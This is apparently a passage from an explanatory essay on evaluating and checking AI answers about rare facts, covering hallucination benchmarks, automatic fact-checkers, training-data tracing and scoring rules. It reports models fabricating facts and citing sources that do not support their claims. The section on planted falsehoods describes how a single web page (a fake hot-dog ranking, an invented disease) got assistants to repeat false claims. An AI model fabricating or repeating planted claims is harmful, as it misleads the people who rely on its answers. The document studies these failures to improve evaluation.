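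The experiments also use different standards of rarity. A name with 15 matches in 2.3 trillion tokens is very rare. A paper with 40 citations has its title in the reference lists of 40 other papers, and probably on its authors' home pages as well, so many of the niche papers may be too well known to count as rare in PhantomBench. Jung and Gonen also made their comparison mostly with small open models, whereas Fan and colleagues used leading commercial ones such as GPT-5.2. A small model may retain so little about a rare name that it cannot tell it from an invented one, while a larger model retains enough to recognise it. If so, the gap between how models respond to invented names and rare ones should widen as models grow, and PhantomBench would become a less accurate guide to rare facts. Nobody seems to have tested this by running models of several sizes on both sets of questions.

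The HalluHard experiment has only 50 questions in each group, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points for any one model. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on niche items, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

### A paired test

Because a model can do well on invented names by refusing everything, and can appear knowledgeable on real ones by always answering, testers need both kinds of question. Suppose a tester asks two models for the birthdays of 100 obscure real people and 100 invented people, using the same wording throughout:

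| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a date for a real person | 80 | 50 |
| Gives a date for an invented person | 60 | 10 |

The 60 and the 10 in the bottom row are all fabrications, so B fabricates far less about people who don't exist. But the top row shows that B also declines half of the questions about real people, while A declines a fifth. The difference between the rows matters most, because it shows how much a model's rate of answering depends on whether the person is real. That difference is 20 points for A and 40 for B. If someone asks about equal numbers of real and invented people, 57% of A's answers will be about real people, compared with 83% of B's.

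Judging by these numbers, B seems to have a better signal than A, not just a stricter threshold. If B's developer relaxed its threshold until B answered 80 questions about real people, as A does, B would answer about 33 about invented people, compared with A's 60. This assumes, as did the earlier estimates of what a model loses by abstaining, that each model's confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for real people and one for invented people.

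These results don't show whether the dates for real people are right. Suppose A is right about 60 of its 80 real people, and B about only 15 of its 50. Then B is good at recognising which names are real but makes up most of the dates it gives for them, and A is the better source despite its fabrications about invented people. If instead A is right about 24 and B about 40, B is clearly the better source, because although it declines to answer about half of the real people, only one in five of its answers is wrong. The table would be identical in both cases, so a tester has to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for the real people.

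The published results from HalluLens can be combined in this way, although Bang and colleagues present them as separate tasks:

| | Answered real questions | Answered them correctly | Accepted invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43% | 32% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 17% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 53% | 42% |

Llama 3.1 8B declined almost every question and Mistral 7B answered almost every one, and for both models, willingness to answer hardly depended on whether the subject was real. GPT-4o and the largest Llama distinguished real subjects from invented ones much better, though they made different trade-offs between answering and abstaining. On invented names alone, Llama 3.1 8B looks three times as reliable as GPT-4o because it declined so often. All four models date from 2024. The comparison is rough because the questions about real subjects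 asked for a precise fact, while those about invented subjects asked for a general description.

Dasu and colleagues matched their questions more closely. They took 91 of their impossible requests and made each one solvable with as few changes as possible, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. The models produced ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Only one of the 1,547 responses to solvable requests was a wrongful refusal, so the models could have been much more cautious. However, the design did not require the real packages to be obscure. A model could pass by recognising popular packages and refusing all others, including rare real ones.

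In a test of rare facts, the real items must be as obscure as the facts of interest, and the invented names must resemble the real ones. Jung and Gonen asked two people to rate their invented names against rare real ones. The invented technical terms did well, but the invented names of events, places and works seemed significantly less specific than real ones, which could help a model spot them.

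Testers should also distinguish "I have no record of her" from "she does not exist". Both are suitable replies about an invented schoolteacher, and PhantomBench counts both as abstention. But if the schoolteacher is real and only a local newspaper recorded her existence, "I have no record of her" is an honest abstention, while "she does not exist" is a confident false statement.

Even well-matched questions about invented people and real people with known answers leave out the town councillor, whose name appears often in the model's training data but whose birthday never does. A third group of questions could cover people like her by asking about names that are common in a large corpus and facts that the corpus does not contain.

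## Checking one answer when sources are few or absent

A tester already knows the schoolteacher's birthday when asking a model for it, but someone who wants to learn the date has only the model's answer, say 12 March, and whatever evidence they can find. Whether they search the web themselves or have a second model do it, they look for evidence that would exist if the answer were true, then work out what finding it or not finding it implies about the answer.

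### What an empty search shows

Bayes' rule turns this into a short calculation. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A search result multiplies those odds by a factor:

odds after the search = odds before × (share of true claims that give this result ÷ share of false claims that give it)

Suppose, for illustration, that the date is as likely to be true as false before the search, so the odds are 1. Suppose also that the searcher would find a supporting page for 60% of true claims of this kind and 2% of fabrications. The search then finds nothing for 40% of true claims and 98% of fabrications. An empty search therefore lowers the odds to 0.40/0.98, or 0.41, which is a 29% chance that the date is right. If the searcher would find a page for 99% of true claims, the odds would fall to 0.01/0.98, which is a chance of about 1%.

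An empty search is therefore strong evidence only against a claim that would be easy to find if it were true, such as a head of state's birthday rather than a private person's. The strength of the evidence also depends on where the reader searches. A register of births lists nearly everyone born in its district, so if her name isn't there under 12 March, the reader can almost rule out that date. After an empty web search, the reader should still give it a 29% chance.

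Finding a page multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.60/0.02, or 30, which raises the chance of truth to about 97%. But the 2% applies to fabrications, and some false claims come from published sources that a searcher can find. If 30% of false claims of this kind have a page, the odds are multiplied by only 2 and the chance is about 67%.

| Share of claims with a findable page | Chance of truth if the search finds nothing | Chance of truth if it finds a page |
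|---|---|---|
| 60% of true claims, 2% of false ones | 29% | 97% |
| 99% of true claims, 2% of false ones | 1% | 98% |
| 60% of true claims, 30% of false ones | 36% | 67% |

A 50% starting chance of being right is too high for an answer about an obscure subject. Only about 5% of the answers that Cheang and colleagues collected on their least-viewed subjects were right. If the starting chance is 5%, finding a page raises it to 61% in the first row of the table, and finding none lowers it to 2%.

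A match is also stronger evidence when the claim is precise. A made-up birthday would rarely match a printed one, so a page with exactly that date is better evidence than the 2% implies. A match on the claim that the teacher was devoted to her pupils is weak evidence, because even a made-up claim of that kind would match almost any obituary.

Finally, the 60% depends on three things. A supporting page has to exist, the search has to return it, and the reader has to recognise that it supports the claim. Chances of 80%, 85% and 88% multiply to about 60%. A checker that is weak at any of these steps will miss more true claims, so when it finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the claim is false.

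### Splitting, searching, reading and deciding

Automatic checkers go through the same steps. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) first splits biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score is the share of these facts that a chosen source, here English Wikipedia, supports. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, and its score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became rarer.

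FActScore labels each relevant fact as supported or not supported, so a fact that Wikipedia doesn't mention gets the same label as one that Wikipedia contradicts. Min and colleagues define the score relative to a source, not as truth, and their examples show why "not supported" shouldn't be read as "false". They examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were claims that the annotators thought an article would have mentioned if they were true, including that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* and that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. Articles about film actors usually list their films, so the lack of a mention is evidence against the first claim. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because plenty of actors give to charity without a Wikipedia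 editor recording it.

Three more of the 30 were mistakes by the annotators. The claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* was in Wikipedia, but in the newspaper's article rather than Arbore's. Errors like this could explain part of the fall from 80% to 16%. Articles about obscure people are probably shorter and so leave out more true facts, but Min and colleagues did not separate this effect from the models' errors.

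The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google. For each claim, a language model (GPT-3.5 in the original, according to Bang and colleagues) writes a search query, reads the results, and repeats this for five rounds before deciding whether the results support the claim. This covers far more rare facts than an encyclopedia does. But Fan and colleagues point out that the search service SAFE uses returns only snippets, the few lines under each search result. The supporting text may be in a table or footnote that no snippet shows.

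In one example from physics, a model cited a 2016 review of leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, for the claim that they could contribute to a certain rare particle decay. The review does discuss this, but SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the review was about leptoquarks in general. Its explanation included the fact that the full text had not been available.

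Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that snippets show the supporting passage only half the time. The share of true claims that a checker confirms drops from 60% to 30%, and the share of fabrications it confirms drops from 2% to 1%. The chance that a claim is true after an empty search then rises from 29% to 41%. A checker that still answers "no" after an empty search will reject more true rare facts, even though the pages supporting them still exist.

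Fan and colleagues built a judge for their benchmark, HalluHard, that opens the pages it finds. In each round it fetches up to two web pages and one PDF and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A language model then decides whether this is enough or to search again, for up to five rounds. To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each checker agreed with the labels the students settled on, and how often the students agreed with each other.

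| | Whether the reference is real | Whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The six-point gap between HalluHard's judge and SAFE is only about seven claims, so its size is uncertain. About half of the cases that the judge got right and SAFE got wrong were caused by missing context. The rest depended on how literally a checker compares the claim with the source. The students disagreed for the same reason, since one wanted the source to use the claim's own terms and the other accepted a paraphrase. HalluHard's judge can also be too literal. It rejected a real article because the citation ended on page 644 instead of 645.

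Other checkers disagree more. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two of them to 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a tool that writes answers based on Reddit comments. MiniCheck found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and a language model acting as judge found none for 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, which is fewer than a third of the claims flagged by at least one checker, so the verdict on a claim can depend on which checker is used.

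A checker can be accurate on average and still be unreliable on a single claim. The automatic versions of FActScore could come within two percentage points of the human score for each model. But the version that came closest for ChatGPT's biographies was not the most accurate on individual facts. It wrongly accepted some facts and wrongly rejected others, and these errors cancelled out in the total. A version that was more accurate on individual facts mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, which inflated its score. Cancellation is fine for ranking models, but it doesn't help someone check a single fact, such as a birthday.

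### Real references that do not support the claim

A model that can search may cite a page for its answer. HalluHard tests how far readers can rely on such citations. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, each followed by two further questions. Except in coding, the judge checks whether each reference exists and whether it supports the claim. Averaged over the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% of cases without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%.

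A hallucination here is a claim without proper support, whether or not it is true. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues report bad references and unsupported content separately. Their judge counts the content as unsupported whenever the reference fails, so subtracting the first rate from the second gives the share of claims with a real reference that does not support them:

| | Reference missing or wrong | Content unsupported | Real reference, content unsupported |
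|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It halved the share of claims with a real reference that did not support them for Opus 4.5, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the models cite. Opus 4.5 cites more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 retrieves more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from a search result. A model that cannot open a paper has only the title from which to infer the contents. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones with better tools for reading documents may do better.

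Nearly every published paper has a public record, so if a search finds no record of a cited paper, the reference is almost certainly wrong. The claim may still be true, because a model might remember a fact correctly and invent a source for it. If the paper exists but doesn't mention the claim, the citation doesn't support the claim, but that doesn't make the claim false.

The source may also contradict the claim. In one of HalluHard's examples, a model stated that the SimpleQA test covers time-sensitive knowledge and correctly cited the paper that introduced the test, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. Only a reader who opens the source can tell these cases apart, because the citation looks the same in all of them. In Min and colleagues' 2023 study, 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences had a citation, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence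 of a citation was little guide to whether a sentence was supported. GPT-5.2's results with search suggest that newer models still have this problem.

### Why silence needs its own verdict

A checker should have at least three verdicts. A claim is supported if a source states it, and contradicted if a source states something incompatible with it. If the checker finds neither, the verdict should be "no evidence".

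Saeed and Razniewski (2026) show in *LLMpedia* how much the third verdict affects the measured error rate. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. If a checker with only two verdicts counted the unsettled claims as false, the error rate would appear to be about 32%, and if it left them out, under 2%. The real rate could be anywhere in between, because Wikipedia does not show how many of the unsettled claims are false.

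Even the 1.2% may be too high. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the automatic verdicts, 33 of each kind, and judged only 24 of the claims to be contradicted, so the annotator must have rejected at least nine of the checker's 33 contradictions. The checker was more reliable on the other two verdicts.

About 43% of the subjects had no Wikipedia article. For these, Saeed and Razniewski searched a list of 133 vetted websites, including encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. This was meant to avoid the low-quality pages that an open search would return, but such a list would probably leave out the schoolteacher's local newspaper too. The stricter a checker is about sources, the less it can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and an open search finds a page for 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones, while a vetted list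 has a page for 20% and 1%. Finding a page raises the chance that the claim is true to 95% with the vetted list and 67% with the open search. Finding none lowers it to 45% with the list and 36% with the open search.

A claim should arguably fail verification when there is no evidence about it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the claim. It argues against having only two verdicts, and uses "uncertain" for claims that relevant evidence addresses but does not resolve. Its "refute" verdict covers both contradicted claims and claims with no substantive evidence, so it means only that we lack grounds to accept the claim, not that the claim is false.

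This rule is sensible for claims about scientific consensus, because a real consensus leaves a large literature. Finding no sources is then as informative as it is for a head of state's birthday. For the schoolteacher, the same rule would label a date "refuted" when it still has a 29% chance of being right, and most people who saw the label would not look up its definition.

A third verdict can also be too broad. In *ElementCheck* (2026), "not enough evidence" covers both claims that the search results cannot verify and claims that some results support and others contradict. A reader should look elsewhere in the first case and decide which source to trust in the second.

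A verdict of "no evidence" may also result from a fault in the checker. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran 293 claims through a checker based on a 9-billion-parameter model. In one condition, they gave it a small collection of passages that made the evidence easy to find. It still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although it had the complete evidence in front of it for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model declined to decide. In the other 18, it reached a definite verdict, but automatic safeguards overruled it.

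One such claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The checker retrieved the sentence confirming that the holiday does honour them and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A safeguard found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". More searching could not have helped, because the checker already had the evidence it needed. Checkers that searched repeatedly needed two to nine times as many calls to the model, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

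With the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and repeated searching did not recover the loss. For a rare fact, the one relevant page is hard to find, and the checker may also misread it.

"No evidence" is more useful when the checker also reports where it looked, whether it opened any relevant pages, and whether a true claim would normally appear there. A reader should doubt a claimed birthday much more after "the register for her district has no such birth" than after "I found no web page with her birthday, but private people often have none".

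### Tracing an answer to the training text

A web search can miss the obituary if the newspaper has since taken it down. The training text would still contain it, so searching that text could show whether the model had anything to recall.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares answers from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models with their published training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data and keeps those least likely to recur by chance. It then displays up to ten documents containing each stretch, all within about five seconds. It is this fast because its index lists every starting point in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase as in a dictionary, without reading the whole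 collection.

In one example, OLMo stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlighted the statement and showed a web page with the same words. It usually links to the original page too, and the reader can then judge whether the page is reliable.

This would be harder in the schoolteacher's case. If the model answered that she was born on 12 March 1935, the words "born on 12 March 1935" might match biographies of strangers, and a match is relevant only if the document is about her. In an early version of OLMoTrace, a human expert gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it.

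A missing match does not prove that the model made the date up either. The obituary may have printed "March 12th", which would leave no long stretch of identical words to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports the same weakness in computer code. When someone renamed the variables, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at finding the source of longer passages, because each new name interrupted the match.

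It would be better to search the training text for the teacher's name and read every document that mentions her. There should be few of them. If none gives her birthday in any form, the model cannot have recalled it. The date is then almost certainly a fabrication. (The same reasoning would not work for her year of birth, since a model could calculate that from her age and the date of her death.)

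When a model's training text is public, tracing an answer to that text can show whether the model was repeating something or making it up, which a web search cannot settle. Tracing does not show whether the source was right, since it can lead to a misprint as easily as to a correct date. For most commercial models, outsiders can search only the web, where pages disappear and new ones can appear after the model's training ended.

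### Falsehoods planted on a single page

The earlier calculation depends heavily on how many false claims have a web page. In 2026, Thomas Germain of the BBC showed how easily a single page can get AI systems to repeat a false claim. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, putting himself first and basing the ranking on a contest that never took place. Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, or at least not as quickly.

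Gizmodo notes that hardly anyone had ever searched for the topic, so a single page could easily dominate it. The assistants found the only source there was and reported it accurately. HalluHard's judge, which checks only whether a reference exists and supports the claim, would have passed the answer.

Gizmodo later got different results. When it asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI answer said no prominent ones were known for it. ChatGPT first made up a ranking of well-known journalists, which it described as hypothetical. When pressed for real information, it traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. A good checker should have reported roughly that from the start, though by the time Gizmodo asked, there was news coverage to draw on.

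Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival claim that put herself first, but the assistant she tried still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his claim had appeared in more places, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, the assistant counted a debunking as support for the claim. *CoVer* (2026) describes a checker designed to avoid this mistake. Before it accepts a claim, it checks whether the supporting passages establish the claim independently or merely quote a claim, rumour or headline. But it has only two verdicts, so it labels a claim that fails this test "refuted", even if the claim is true but poorly supported.

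Extra pages help only when they are independent. Suppose again that 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones have a page stating them. One page raises the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 67%. A second, independent page with the same rates raises it to 80%. If the second page copied the first, the chance stays at 67%, and further copies don't change it.

An older case became widely known in April 2026, when the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) recorded it in a database of AI incidents. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they described it in two blog posts and two preprints, papers that no reviewer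 had checked. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers responded to questions about symptoms that did not name the condition.

Testers who invent names first check that no page mentions them. Pages did mention the invented disease bixonimania, so a model that had learned to abstain on unknown names would have had no reason to abstain. But the preprints about it contained many warnings. They included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up. A checker that read the full text should have caught these warnings, but one that read only snippets might have missed them. People missed them too. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three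 researchers cited the preprints as genuine in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their article. Before the retraction, a reader looking for a second source would have found that article.

A single page is weaker evidence when someone could gain from publishing a false one. Hardly anyone has a reason to publish a wrong birthday for a retired schoolteacher, so the main risk there is an honest misprint. Companies, however, gain from recommending their own products. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, relied about 44% of the time on a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. He also found medical and financial examples. For claims like these, 30% may be too low an estimate of the share of false claims that appear on a page, and a single page from an interested party should hardly change anyone's mind.

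### Scoring answers without an answer key

When no source exists, a tester might still try to learn from the answers of other people or models. Taking the majority answer fails when most respondents make the same mistake, as models often do. Economists and psychologists have devised more sophisticated rules that also use what each respondent says about the others.

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, picks the answer that turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. Suppose 65% say yes, but respondents predicted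 on average that 75% would. "No" then has 35% of the answers against a predicted 25%, so the rule picks "no" even though most people said yes.

The rule works when a sizeable minority knows the truth and also knows that most people don't. Rare facts seldom have such a minority. Suppose 100 people say when the schoolteacher was born, and only one of them has read the obituary. The other 99 guess evenly over the year, and everyone predicts that each date will get about 0.3% of the answers. The right date gets at least 1%, which makes it surprisingly popular, but so are the roughly 87 other dates that people guessed. About 11 of those would have come up twice or more, so one of them would usually beat the right date.

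If ten of the 100 had read the obituary, the right date would stand out, but an ordinary vote would find it too. If the obituary had the misprint, both methods would pick 21 March. Asking one model a hundred times would not create a knowledgeable minority, because every sample comes from the same weights.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 to encourage honest reports when nobody can check them. It pays people according to how well each report predicts someone else's. The crudest version rewards agreement, which would penalize knowledge of rare facts. Suppose a model recalls 12 March for the teacher. A second model has a 1% chance of recalling the same date, and otherwise it guesses, choosing 15 June 5% of the time and spreading its other guesses evenly. The first model would match the second about 1.3% of the time by answering 12 March and about 5% of the time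 by answering 15 June, so training it on this reward would teach it to give the popular guess.

Better versions give a larger reward for agreement on unusual answers. If the reward for a match is divided by how often a guesser would give that date, then the average reward for 12 March is nearly five times that for 15 June, so the model's best strategy is to give the date it recalls. This might be useful in training, over thousands of questions, but it can't settle a single answer, because the two models would still disagree almost 99% of the time even when the first was right.

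Peer prediction also rewards a model for reporting what it has learned, whether or not it is true. Two models that had both learned the misprint would earn the full reward for answering 21 March.
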